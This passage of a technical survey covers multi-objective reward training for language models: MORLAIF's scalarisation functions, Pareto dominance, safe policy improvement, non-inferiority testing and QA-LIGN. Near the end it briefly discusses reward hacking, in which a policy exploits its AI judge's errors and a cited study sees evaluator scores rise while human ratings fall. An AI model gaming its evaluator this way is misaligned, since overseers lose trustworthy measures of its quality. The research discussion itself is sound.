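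MORLAIF also differs from its baseline in using human data. Williams fitted the weights in the weighted sum to human preferences, while the single preference model learned only from AI verdicts. This difference probably explains little of the gain, because formulas without fitted weights were about as accurate.

Crowdworkers compared two versions of Llama 2 7B in conversation. At each turn they saw an answer from each version, in random order, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Across 4,238 ratings, they preferred the MORLAIF policy by what Williams calls a large margin. (The paper charts the win rates but gives no percentages in the text.) In a second comparison, with 4,281 ratings, a Llama policy trained with the small GPT-2-medium preference models did as well as the baseline, whose preference model was much larger.

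In comparisons of single answers to HH-RLHF test prompts, GPT-4-Turbo had to choose a winner. MORLAIF's win rate was very high for GPT-2-medium and fell as model size increased, although Williams still describes it as significant for the larger models. Williams concludes that the method may help less with frontier models.

For Llama 2 7B, GPT-4-Turbo's win rate for MORLAIF was about equal to the human win rate plus the human tie rate. Williams takes this as a sign that GPT-4-Turbo is a reasonable substitute for human raters, but it also suggests that GPT-4-Turbo favored MORLAIF more than people did. If people had given MORLAIF 50% wins, 20% ties and 30% losses, a judge with the same preferences and no option to tie should split the ties evenly and give it about 60%. A win rate of 70% would mean that every tie had gone to MORLAIF. GPT-4 and human raters also differ in HackerNoon's *Personalized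 Soups*, which compares ways to train for several preferences. GPT-4 gave the highest average win rate to a method that merges model parameters, while people gave it to multi-objective training.

### What an overall win rate leaves open

The crowdworkers' ratings are good evidence that people preferred the MORLAIF policy overall, but they can't show whether it was a Pareto improvement on the baseline, because an overall preference is a kind of scalarisation. Suppose a judge adds up helpfulness, detail and factuality with equal weights, and a new policy's answers differ from the baseline's by (+2, +1, −1) on every prompt. The new policy's total is 2 higher each time, so it wins every comparison even though it is always less factual.

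To check for a Pareto improvement, we would need both policies' average scores on each of the thirteen principles, on the same prompts and from the same judge. The report would have to state whether higher or lower is better, since a high "toxicity" score could mean that a response is toxic or that it isn't. Ideally, the judge should not be one of the preference models used in training, because the policy has learned to raise those models' scores.

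Each difference would also need a margin of error. Suppose MORLAIF exactly matched the baseline on every principle, and each test had a 5% chance of wrongly showing a loss. Thirteen independent tests would then show at least one loss 49% of the time.

Williams does not report how the trained policies score on individual principles such as factuality or toxicity, so we don't know whether MORLAIF dominates its baseline. The paper reports the preference models' accuracy on each principle, the correlations between GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts and the effect of dropping principles, and its appendices contain the judging prompts and the details of the human study. Yet Williams lists the chance to examine outputs on each principle among the method's advantages. The missing scores would have been fairly easy to obtain, because GPT-3.5-Turbo could have compared the trained policies' answers using the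 same prompts. Even with those scores, the two policies might have been incomparable, since one of two equally good policies dominates the other only one time in 2,048 on twelve independent scores.

### Which scalarisations agree with dominance

The choice of scalarisation function determines whether training respects dominance. A function fully respects dominance if a dominating answer always gets a higher reward than the answer it dominates. It weakly respects dominance if the dominating answer never gets a lower reward but sometimes gets an equal one.

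Williams requires every function to be monotone in each score, so that gradient-based training stays tractable. Under the paper's definition, the reward may rise or fall as a given score increases, but not both. This doesn't guarantee that the reward agrees with Pareto dominance, because a reward that falls whenever factuality rises would qualify. Two of the functions in the paper don't meet even this definition.

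| Function | Can a dominated answer get a higher reward? | Can it get an equal reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, all weights positive | No | No |
| Weighted sum, one weight negative | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum | No | Yes |
| Lower quantile | No | Yes |
| Median | No | Yes |
| Geometric mean, all scores positive | No | No |
| Geometric mean, some scores negative | Yes | Yes |
| Soft max-min | Yes | Yes |
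| Variance-penalised mean | Yes | Yes |

Williams set the weights in the weighted sum by logistic regression, which finds the combination of principle scores that best predicts human choices. Only sycophancy received a negative weight. Williams infers that people had tended to choose the more sycophantic answer, which implies that a higher score on this principle means less sycophancy. When two answers tie on every other principle, the negative weight therefore gives the more sycophantic one a higher reward, even though the other answer dominates it.

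Because the scores are separate, a developer can correct this without collecting new feedback. A weight of zero would leave the two answers tied, and a positive weight would restore full agreement with dominance. Williams found that either change slightly lowers accuracy on the human data, as expected if those data reward sycophancy.

The minimum, lower quantile and median never reverse a dominance relation, but many improvements leave them unchanged. The minimum gives (0, 1) and (0, 3) the same reward of 0. The lower quantile, which Williams set at one third, depends only on the lower scores. With thirteen principles, the median is the seventh-highest score, so the six lowest could all fall without changing the reward.

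**Geometric mean.** This function, also called the Bernoulli–Nash function, multiplies the $n$ scores and takes the $n$th root. It agrees fully with dominance when all the scores are positive. A single zero makes the whole product zero, so (0, 1) and (0, 3) tie again. Negative scores are a bigger problem. The formula gives (−2, −2) a reward of 2 and (−1, −1) a reward of 1, although the second vector dominates the first. Preference models can easily produce negative scores, and Williams does not explain how the experiment handled them. One could make every score positive by exponentiating it, but answers would then rank exactly as they do under the plain average:

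$$\Big(\prod_{i=1}^n e^{R_i}\Big)^{1/n}=e^{\frac1n\sum_i R_i}.$$

**Soft max-min.** This is a gentler version of the minimum, in which lower scores get more weight:

$$f(R)=\sum_i p_i R_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{-R_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-R_j/T}} .$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the low scores count. With $T=1$, the reward is 0 for (0, 0), about 0.27 for (0, 1) and about 0.14 for (0, 3). It rises and then falls as the second score improves, so the function is not monotone. The derivative shows why:

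$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial R_k}=p_k\left[1-\frac{R_k-f}{T}\right].$$

Raising a score also reduces its weight. Once the score is more than $T$ above the weighted average, the lost weight has more effect than the higher score, so raising the score further lowers the reward. This can't happen if all the scores lie within a range no wider than $T$, but Williams gives no value for $T$. A related formula, $-T\log\sum_i e^{-R_i/T}$, also approximates the minimum and increases whenever any score does. With $T=1$, it gives about −0.31 for scores (0, 1) and −0.05 for (0, 3).

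**Variance-penalised mean.** Williams calls this uncertainty-weighted optimisation. It takes the average score $\bar R$ and subtracts a penalty for the spread among the scores:

$$f(R)=\bar R-\lambda\,\frac1n\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2 .$$

With $\lambda=1$, the reward is 0 for (0, 0), 0.25 for (0, 1) and −0.75 for (0, 3), so this function also rises and then falls. Raising a score lowers the reward once that score is more than $1/(2\lambda)$ above the average, which is half a point when $\lambda=1$.

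The penalty makes more sense when all the reward models estimate the same quality, as in earlier work that Williams cites, because a wide spread then suggests that some estimates are wrong. When the models measure different principles, a wide spread may only mean that the answer is very detailed but not concise. Williams left this function out of the accuracy comparison on the grounds that it was meant to change the size of training updates. But the penalty differs between answers, so it can also change which answer gets the higher reward.

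Another weakness of all these functions except the weighted sum is that their rankings can depend on the arbitrary constants in preference-model scores. Suppose two answers to one prompt score (1, 2) and (2, 1.5) for helpfulness and factuality. Taking the minimum ranks the second answer higher, by 1.5 to 1. Adding 2 to every helpfulness score would fit the training comparisons equally well, but the vectors would become (3, 2) and (4, 1.5), and the first answer would rank higher, by 2 to 1.5. The shift doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks the two answers. Williams describes no step that puts the scores on a common scale.

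Subtracting the scores of a baseline answer to the same prompt, which removes the constants, would also give the minimum a useful meaning, because

$$\min_i\big[R_i(x,y)-R_i(x,b)\big]\ge 0$$

holds exactly when answer $y$ is no worse than the baseline answer $b$ on any principle.

Williams found no difference between the scalarisations beyond noise. The test used GPT-2-medium, with GPT-4-Turbo comparing the resulting policies. One possible reason is that GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts on some principles were fairly strongly correlated, and an answer that does well on most principles will earn a high reward under most formulas. Soft max-min is also close to the plain average when $T$ is large. The result doesn't rule out differences on individual principles, since two policies can have the same overall win rate even if one is more factual and the other more detailed.

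### Later work on separate judgements

The 2026 experiments of Zhi and colleagues, described earlier, repeat Williams's basic comparison with newer models and report each benchmark separately. The table shows how far the policy trained on separate scores led the one trained on a single overall score:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +6.84 | +0.37 |
| GPQA | +2.52 | +1.01 |
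| LiveCodeBench | 0.00 | +1.00 |
| Arena-Hard | +2.00 | +1.20 |
| Creative Writing | +5.01 | −0.29 |
| MT-Bench | +1.13 | −0.44 |
| WildBench | +2.61 | +0.16 |

With Qwen2.5-7B, the policy trained on separate scores dominates the other policy. With Qwen3-8B, it has the higher average but trails on Creative Writing and MT-Bench, so the two policies are incomparable. Both gaps are under half a point, so they may be noise. The smaller advantage with the stronger model fits what Williams found, though two models are weak evidence for a trend.

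Keeping the judgements separate has a theoretical advantage. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites a 2024 result that reward learning with the Bradley–Terry loss can fail to respect a preference that all annotators share. In Williams's single-model baseline, the principles drawn for each comparison take the place of annotators, so the preference model could in theory give an answer the lower score even if it is better under every principle. With separate preference models and positive weights, the combined reward is always higher for an answer that every model scores higher, although the models can still be wrong.

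*Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) also uses AI feedback on several objectives, but applies it to traffic control instead of language models. It reports balanced policies that reflect different users' priorities.

Later work gives more reason to think that the choice of scalarisation matters, at least in theory. Weighted sums can miss policies on the Pareto front, as they missed policy A in the worked comparison. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) mentions the Tchebycheff function as an alternative, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall of any score from its ideal value.

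The best scores that A, B or C achieved on each quality are (0.80, 0.60, 0.80). If these are the ideal, the largest shortfall is 0.10 for A and 0.15 for both B and C, so the Tchebycheff function with equal weights chooses A. Like the minimum, it agrees only weakly with dominance, because improving a score that isn't the furthest from its ideal doesn't change the result.

A scalarisation built into training is also hard to change later. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses a policy trained under one set of weights and used where another set applies. When the drift penalty is small, the policy concentrates on the answer that is best under the training weights. Suppose the possible answers score (5, 1) and (3, 4), and training puts 80% of the weight on the first quality. The weighted scores are 4.2 and 3.2, so the policy learns to give the first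 answer. For a user who weights both qualities equally, that answer scores 3 and the other scores 3.5. As Williams says, a developer can change MORLAIF's weights without retraining the preference models, but the developer still has to retrain the policy. The alternative in the 2026 paper is to choose the weights when the model is in use and then select the answer that suits them.

The measured effects of combining rewards differently are modest. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained models to call software tools, using two programmed checks as rewards and no AI judge. It compared adding the rewards and then normalising the sum within each group with normalising each reward before adding them. With equal weights, the better method depended on the model. Normalising first raised overall accuracy from 32.55% to 33.82% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but lowered it from 36.27%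 to 35.58% for one with 3 billion.

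## Multi-Objective SPIBB: no loss on any reward with high probability

Williams measured whether people preferred the new policy overall, which doesn't show whether it became worse on any single principle. Three years earlier, in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) had introduced a training method for finding a policy that, with high probability, does no worse than the baseline on any reward. The method applies to small decision problems with a finite set of states and actions. They tested it on a grid world and hospital records, not on language models.

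In safe policy improvement, a learner has records of how a baseline policy behaved, such as doctors' past treatment decisions, but can't try anything out. It has to propose a policy that is probably no worse than the baseline. Earlier methods did this for a single reward. One of them, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), copies the baseline wherever the records are too few to judge a change. Satija and colleagues extended it to several rewards.

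### The requirement

Let $J_k(\pi)$ be the total of reward $k$ that policy $\pi$ can expect, where each further step into the future shrinks a reward by a factor $\gamma$. Given the recorded data $D$, a new policy $\pi$ is acceptable relative to the baseline $\pi_b$ if

$$P\big(J_k(\pi)-J_k(\pi_b)>-\zeta\ \text{ for every } k \,\big|\, D\big)>1-\delta .$$

The user chooses the margin $\zeta$, the largest acceptable loss, and the risk $\delta$. Because "for every $k$" is inside the probability, $\delta$ limits the chance that the loss exceeds $\zeta$ on at least one reward. With five rewards and $\delta=0.1$, that chance is below 10% in total, not 10% for each reward.

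The aim is to find the acceptable policy with the highest weighted sum $\sum_k\lambda_k J_k(\pi)$, where the user sets the weights $\lambda_k$. The weights determine which improvement to pursue but don't affect what counts as a loss. A user who chooses them badly can therefore miss a useful improvement, but no reward should get much worse.

### A linear program for each state

The learner doesn't know the true environment, so it estimates one from the records. A state is a situation in which the policy has to act. In each state $x$, the learner chooses the probabilities $\pi(a\mid x)$ of the available actions by solving

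$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\hat q_\lambda(x,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a e(x,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid x)-\pi_b(a\mid x)\big|\le\varepsilon ,\qquad \sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\hat A_k(x,a)\ge 0\ \text{ for every } k .$$

Here $\hat q_\lambda(x,a)$ is the estimated weighted return after action $a$. The first constraint limits how far the new policy may move from the baseline. The bound $e(x,a)$ on an action's estimation error shrinks as records of that action accumulate, so the policy can change most where data are plentiful.

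The second constraint requires the new mix of actions to have an average advantage of at least zero on each reward. The advantage $\hat A_k(x,a)$ is the estimated gain in reward $k$ from taking action $a$ once in state $x$ and then following the baseline, instead of following the baseline throughout.

Checking each state separately is enough because a policy's total gain on a reward is the sum of these average advantages, each weighted by how often the new policy visits the state. If none of them is negative, the total isn't either. The constraint is stricter than the original requirement because it doesn't let a gain in one state make up for a loss in another. For a language model, where each prompt would be a state, it would forbid an expected loss on any prompt, not just an average loss across prompts.

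The resulting guarantee, Proposition 3.1 in the paper, holds in every state with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$v_k^{\pi}(x)-v_k^{\pi_b}(x)\ \ge\ -\frac{\varepsilon\, v_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\quad\text{for every } k .$$

Here $v_k^{\pi}(x)$ is the return on reward $k$ from state $x$ onward, and $v_{\max}$ is its largest possible absolute value. The right-hand side serves as the margin $\zeta$, which can be very wide. With $\gamma=0.99$, as in the experiments, the guaranteed limit on the loss is $100\,\varepsilon\,v_{\max}$. Returns lie between $-v_{\max}$ and $v_{\max}$, so no policy can lose more than $2v_{\max}$, and the guarantee is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.02. In theory, adding rewards weakens the guarantee only slightly, because the error bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

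### One state by hand

Suppose the baseline chooses among three actions with equal probability, and there are two equally weighted rewards. The advantages below are hypothetical, and the example leaves out the limit on deviation.

| Choice | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: all three actions equally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First action | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Second action | +5 | −1 | +4 |
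| Third action | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Second and third actions equally | +3 | 0 | +3 |

The second action has the highest plain sum but lowers reward 2. Under the componentwise constraint, the policy may choose the second action at most as often as the third, because each use of the second lowers reward 2 by one point and each use of the third raises it by one. The first action has the worst sum and does not improve reward 2, so the best policy drops it and splits its choices evenly between the other two, for a gain of (3, 0).

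Changing the weights would not have singled out this mix. The weighted sum favours the second action alone when reward 2 has less than twice the weight of reward 1, and the third action alone when it has more than twice the weight. At exactly twice the weight, the two actions and every mix of them tie.

The linear program's solution uses up all the slack on reward 2, so its estimated gain on that reward is exactly zero. If the estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, the policy will actually do worse than the baseline on reward 2 about half the time. The limit on deviation from the baseline keeps such losses small. For example, with $e=0.3$ for all three actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the policy could move only halfway from the baseline to the even mix, for an estimated gain of (1.5, 0).

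### Navigating a grid with pits

The first experiments used 100 randomly generated 10-by-10 grids. An agent had to travel from one corner to the opposite corner, and each square had a 30% chance of holding a pit. One reward gave 1,000 points for reaching the goal and subtracted one point for every other step. The other subtracted one point for each action taken in a pit. The baseline policies mixed the best policy with random moves in four proportions, and the learner was trained on between 10 and 2,000 recorded trajectories.

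Satija and colleagues compared four methods. The first maximised the weighted sum, the second added the advantage constraint, and the third added both that constraint and the limit on deviation. The fourth split the records, found a policy using one part and kept it only if confidence bounds from the other part showed no loss on either reward. A run failed if the new policy took longer to reach the goal or spent more time in pits than the baseline, and the target was a failure rate below 10%.

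Maximising the weighted sum failed often, however much data the learner had. The advantage constraint alone also failed often with few records, but less often with many, as expected if estimation error is the cause. The two cautious methods failed less than 10% of the time at every dataset size, although loosening the deviation limit to $\varepsilon=1$ raised the failure rate. Proposition 3.1 doesn't guarantee most of this success, because it is informative only for the smallest of the three values of $\varepsilon$ in the main test (0.01, 0.1 and 1).

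The researchers then added more kinds of pit, each with its own reward. With up to 17 rewards, the method could still improve on the baseline while keeping failures rare. Beyond that, both cautious methods mostly kept the baseline. So extra rewards barely widen the error bound, but they make it hard to find a change that improves at least one reward without lowering any other.

### Treating sepsis

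The second experiment used the intensive-care records of 20,954 patients with sepsis. The researchers grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states and the treatments into 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressor doses. The first reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 otherwise. The second subtracted 10 points for any treatment that appeared fewer than ten times in the training records for the patient's state, because little is known about its effects. The baseline was the doctors' behaviour.

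The table gives estimates averaged over ten random splits of the data. The two weights are for survival and for avoiding rare treatments. A lower rare-treatment score is better.

| Weights | Method | Survival | Rare treatments | Compared with doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Doctors (baseline) | 64.78 | 13.58 | – |
| 1, 0 | Weighted sum only | 97.68 | 27.64 | Incomparable |
| 1, 0 | With advantage constraint | 91.62 | 15.18 | Incomparable |
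| 1, 0 | With both constraints | 66.11 | 13.42 | Dominates |
| 1, 1 | Weighted sum only | 87.17 | 2.41 | Dominates |
| 1, 1 | With advantage constraint | 86.77 | 2.53 | Dominates |
| 1, 1 | With both constraints | 86.77 | 2.53 | Dominates |
| 0, 1 | Weighted sum only | 58.27 | 0.04 | Incomparable |
| 0, 1 | With advantage constraint | 76.05 | 0.07 | Dominates |
| 0, 1 | With both constraints | 76.07 | 0.07 | Dominates |

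With both constraints, the new policy dominates the doctors' policy under every set of weights. The margin is narrow for the first set, where the new policy leads by 0.16 on rare treatments and the score has a standard deviation of 0.20 across splits. The constraints matter most when the weights are poor. With both weights at zero, the objective contained no information, and the unconstrained method's survival score fell to −89.39, while the constrained method scored 67.73.

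A simpler safeguard would require only that the weighted sum not fall. Satija and colleagues reject it because a large gain on one reward can hide a loss on another. They don't test this in a separate experiment, but their results contain an example. The policy trained for survival alone has an unweighted sum of 97.68 − 27.64 = 70.04, against 51.20 for the doctors. It would easily pass a test on that sum, even though its rare-treatment score is twice as bad as the doctors'.

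Well-chosen weights still improve the results. The fully constrained policy trained for survival alone scores 66.11 on survival, while the one trained with equal weights scores 86.77 and also uses fewer rare treatments. The deviation limit, which the researchers tuned for each case, probably explains the difference. With equal weights, the results are identical with and without the limit, so it seems to have had no effect. With all the weight on survival, the advantage constraint alone didn't prevent a loss, so a tight limit was needed.

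These results are weaker evidence than the form of the guarantee suggests. In the sepsis runs of the method with both constraints, the researchers set $\delta$ to 1 and tuned only $\varepsilon$. The guarantee then holds with probability at least zero, so any policy would satisfy it. The scores are also estimates from old records, since nobody treated patients with the new policies, and the researchers warn against using the policies in hospitals.

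### Testing for no loss on every reward

A language model developer can check the requirement more directly by running the new policy and the baseline on the same prompts. The following calculation is hypothetical and covers only sampling error. More prompts won't correct a reward model that is systematically wrong.

Suppose a judge scores both policies' answers to 1,000 prompts on honesty, and the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 1. Their average then has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{1000}\approx0.032$. The developer is willing to accept an average loss of up to 0.1. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the loss is at least that large and asks whether the data contradict it. At the one-sided 5% level, the new policy passes if its average difference is above

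$$-0.1+1.645\times0.032\approx-0.048 .$$

If honesty hasn't changed at all, the policy passes about 94% of the time.

Finding no significant loss is a much weaker result than passing the non-inferiority test. With 100 prompts, an ordinary one-sided 5% test would miss a true loss of 0.1 about 74% of the time, so a small evaluation would often make a worse policy look safe. The non-inferiority test would wrongly pass a policy with that loss only 5% of the time, because having less data makes the test harder to pass.

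Suppose there are twelve rewards. A policy that truly loses 0.1 on honesty can pass all twelve tests only if it passes the honesty test, which has a 5% chance. The other eleven tests can only make rejection more likely, so claiming no loss on any reward requires no correction for multiple tests. A correction is needed to claim a gain on at least one reward, because each additional test is another chance to find a false gain, as it would be with Williams's thirteen principles. Testing each reward at 5%/12, or about 0.4%, keeps the chance of any false gain to at most 5%.

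Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, prove both results for any correlation between the measures. Spotify, where they work, releases a product change only if at least one "success" measure has improved and no "guardrail" measure has fallen by more than its margin. A test for Pareto improvement has the same structure, with every reward as a guardrail measure and at least one as a success measure.

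The developer can make the correction less strict by naming in advance the rewards that should improve. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example with two success measures and ten guardrails. Each success measure is tested at 2.5%, instead of the 0.4% that would result from dividing 5% by all twelve measures. Schultzberg adds that wrongly passing a guardrail does no harm if a success measure has improved, since releasing the change is then correct. That reasoning doesn't apply to a Pareto claim, which is false if any reward has fallen, but the 5% limit on wrongly passing a policy that lowers a reward still holds.

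Good policies often fail when they must show no loss on any reward. A policy that hasn't changed on any of the twelve rewards passes each test 94% of the time, but it passes all twelve only about 45% of the time if the tests are independent. Positively correlated scores would raise that figure, up to 94% if they were perfectly correlated. Schultzberg and colleagues recommend planning for this by making each test more sensitive. For an overall pass rate of at least 80%, the developer here would need about 1,420 prompts.

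Adding prompts doesn't remove the need for a margin unless the policy improves every reward. With a margin of zero, the developer would have to prove a gain on each reward, so a reward that hasn't changed would pass its test only 5% of the time, however many prompts there are. But because the tests allow a margin, a policy that passes may have lost a little on several rewards.

Passing these tests doesn't protect a series of releases from gradual decline, as true dominance would, because the small losses the tests permit add up. With a margin of 0.1, ten releases in a row could each lose just under 0.1 on honesty, for a total loss of nearly one point. Comparing every release with the original baseline as well as with its predecessor would reveal the decline.

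### Choosing among many candidates

The argument against a correction assumes that the developer tests only one policy. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each with a true loss of 0.1 on one reward and no trouble with the others. If the tests are independent, at least one version will pass 64% of the time. The developer therefore has to correct for the number of candidates, however many rewards there are. The record-splitting method in the gridworld experiments divided the risk by the number of rewards, which wasn't necessary for this purpose, but checked up to ten mixtures of the new policy and the baseline on the same held-out records without correcting for the number of mixtures. The added risk is probably modest because the mixtures are closely related.

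In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) present a method that limits the chance that the selected policy does worse than the baseline by more than a tolerated percentage on any guardrail. They tested it on a technology company's records of text messages sent to users, with 2,949 candidate policies. The aim was to increase user retention, with guardrails that allowed no drop in retention and at most a 50% rise in costs.

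Correcting for all 2,949 policies makes it very hard for any of them to pass. The developer could instead choose a policy using half the data and test it on the other half, but when effects are small, the policy that looks best in one half often fails in the other. SNPL uses all the data for both steps and adds random noise to the selection, so that no single observation has much influence on which policies are selected for testing. The final tests then need a smaller correction. Cho and colleagues report that SNPL found acceptable policies up to four times as often as the alternatives.

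Splitting the data is less of a drawback for language models, since a developer can often collect new prompts and set some aside for a final test. A tolerated percentage would also work poorly with many reward models because their scores contain arbitrary constants, and adding 10 to every score changes what 5% of a score is. A margin on the paired difference doesn't have this problem.

### Safety tests and limits in later work

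The closest language-model counterpart is HC-RLHF, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) tests on models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. HC-RLHF trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, both from existing preference data. It then trains the policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average harm below a limit. Finally, it tests the policy on held-out prompts. If the upper confidence bound on the policy's harm is above the limit, the method returns no policy, and the developer can keep the old one.

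None of 30 trials returned an unsafe policy when the allowed failure rate was 10%. If the trials are independent, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, so it only just supports the claim that the rate stays within 10%.

The limit is a fixed number, zero in those trials, and isn't set relative to a baseline. But the zero point of the harm model's Bradley–Terry scores is arbitrary. Subtracting the starting model's harm score on the same prompts would make the test easier to interpret.

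Chittepu and colleagues provide one componentwise comparison with a baseline. GPT-4 judged the answers of two Llama 3.2 3B models to 100 prompts, one model trained with HC-RLHF and the other with Safe RLHF, an earlier method without the final test. HC-RLHF won 55 and lost 30 on helpfulness, and won 46 and lost 29 on harmlessness. Excluding ties, one-sided sign tests give p-values of about 0.005 and 0.03. Because both are below 0.05, this judge's win rates support the claim of an improvement on both qualities without a correction for multiple testing. The comparison covers one trained model from each method, and another training run could turn out differently.

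*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) instead puts the limits into training, without a final test of this kind. It trains language models to maximise one objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. If a developer set the thresholds at the starting model's scores, training would aim for no loss, and the developer could then check for losses on new prompts.

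Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, return to finite decision problems and require safety during learning as well as at the end. With high probability, every policy their method tries stays within fixed cost limits, and the final policy approaches the Pareto front of the safe policies. They point out that an unsafe policy may dominate a good safe policy on the rewards and so keep it off the ordinary front, which means that deleting the unsafe policies from that front isn't enough to find the safe front. When the limits are the baseline's rewards, any policy that dominates an acceptable one is also acceptable, so this problem can't occur.

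Their strongest guarantee requires a known policy that stays strictly inside every limit. If the limits equaled the baseline's rewards, the baseline would only just meet them, so it couldn't be that policy. Loosening the limits by a margin like the $\zeta$ of Satija and colleagues would put the baseline strictly inside them, and learning could start from it.

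## QA-LIGN and SIPO: revised answers compared with earlier ones

Safe policy improvement compares a trained policy with a baseline policy. When a language model writes an answer, criticises it and writes another, the first answer is a baseline for the second. QA-LIGN rewards a model for improving on its own draft. SIPO has a model write answers meant to beat two existing ones on every quality, then trains it to prefer the new answers.

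### How 167 questions become one reward

*QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual reward model with a questionnaire. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini drafted the questions from three principles, and the researchers lightly edited them. The final questionnaire has 167 questions in 40 groups called dimensions: 13 for helpfulness, 13 for honesty and 14 for harmlessness. An AI judge answers 42 of the questions with true or false and the other 125 with a letter grade, and it can mark any question as not applicable. The true-or-false questions act as gates. For example, a gate in the physical harm dimension checks whether the answer avoids giving specific steps or tools to cause harm, and one of the dimension's graded questions is how well the answer guides the person to safer options.

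An A counts as 1, a B as 0.5, a C as 0.1, a D as −0.5 and an F as −1. If an answer fails any gate in a dimension, the dimension scores −1. Otherwise it gets the lowest of its grades. Averaging the dimensions within each principle gives a reward vector with three components, $s_{hlp}$, $s_{hon}$ and $s_{har}$, and a scalarisation turns these into one number:

$$R=\min\left(s_{har},\ \frac{s_{hlp}+s_{hon}+s_{har}}{3}\right).$$

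Because of the minimum, an answer can't score higher than its harmlessness. Dineen and colleagues write that a single safety violation therefore caps the reward, but the cap can stay high because harmlessness is itself an average. If an answer fails one gate and earns an A on the other 13 harmlessness dimensions, its harmlessness is still 12/14, or 0.86.

During training, the policy writes a draft, a short reflection on the draft's weaknesses and a revision. If the draft scores $R_1$ and the revision $R_2$, the total reward is

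$$r=R_1+R_2+10\max(R_2-R_1,\,0)-\max(R_1-R_2,\,0).$$

The last two terms are the improvement bonus, which uses the draft as its baseline. The bonus adds ten times the difference if the revision scores higher than the draft, and subtracts the difference if it scores lower. GRPO then compares the total rewards of five responses to the same prompt, so the group average is a second baseline.

### Training and results

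Training began with Llama-3.1-8B-Uncensored, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 fine-tuned to answer harmful requests. A frozen copy of the same model was the judge, because safety-tuned models often refuse to grade harmful text. The researchers first taught the model the format with 500 examples. In each, the uncensored model wrote the draft, the judge's scores were turned into a reflection of one or two sentences, and a safety-tuned Llama wrote the revision.

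Reinforcement learning then ran for 100 updates on 1,600 harmful prompts, 16 per update. Scoring every draft and revision on every question takes 16 × 5 × 2 × 167 = 26,720 judgements per update. The run took 8 to 12 hours on eight H200 graphics processors, most of it spent on judging.

The researchers trained two comparison models from the same uncensored Llama with DPO, one for 100 steps and one for 800. In each training pair, the preferred answer came from a safety-tuned Llama and the rejected one from the uncensored model. The longer run used smaller batches, so it processed only twice as many pairs as the shorter one.

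The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled answers to harmful prompts as safe or unsafe. For QA-LIGN, it classified only the revised answers, and a response without a revision counted as unsafe. GPT-4o-mini counted refusals of 200 harmless prompts. The approximate figures in the table are averages of the paper's separate results, weighted by the number of prompts.

| Model | Unsafe, six safety sets | Unsafe, HarmBench attacks | False refusals |
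|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored Llama | about 44% | about 76% | 5.0% |
| After the 500 examples | about 62% | about 81% | – |
| DPO, 100 steps | 34.85% | 67.30% | 4.8% |
| DPO, 800 steps | 18.41% | 43.04% | 6.5% |
| QA-LIGN, 100 steps | 18.72% | 51.78% | 0.67% |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, QA-LIGN scored 4.09% above the uncensored model and nearly 2% above the shorter DPO run. It came within 0.15% of the longer DPO run. Dineen and colleagues report comparable gains on two other reasoning tests.

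On these summary measures, QA-LIGN dominates the 100-step DPO model. It is incomparable with the 800-step model, which gave fewer unsafe answers but refused more harmless requests. The difference in refusals is statistically significant, though the counts are small: about 13 in 200 for the 800-step model and one or two for QA-LIGN. The ALERT dataset supplies 91% of the prompts in the six safety sets, so it largely determines the safety average.

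These tests don't measure honesty, and the paper doesn't give the three principle scores before and after training, so we can't tell whether QA-LIGN produced a Pareto improvement on the qualities it rewarded.

The paper's appendix does include honesty tests, but for a separate experiment without drafts or a bonus. The researchers used the questionnaire's scores to build preference pairs for a variant of DPO, then compared each trained model with its starting model on eight measures, two of them from TruthfulQA. The 8-billion-parameter model improved on seven and tied on one, so it dominates its starting model, although most of the gains are smaller than their margins of error. The models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters each scored worse than their starting models on at least one measure.

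The judge seems fairly accurate. On an existing set of human preferences about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the questionnaire gave the preferred answer the higher score in 94.57% of pairs. Training may still teach a policy to exploit the judge's mistakes. Dineen and colleagues argue that 167 checks make this much harder, since a policy would have to fool all of them at once. But the reward averages over dimensions, so fooling the judge on only a few of them raises the reward. The same model also answers all 167 questions, so its biases can affect many answers at once.

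Using the same model as writer and judge may add to the problem. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) had language models repeatedly revise essays in response to a model's evaluations. The evaluator's scores rose while human ratings fell, without any change to the models' parameters.

### A bonus without a Pareto improvement

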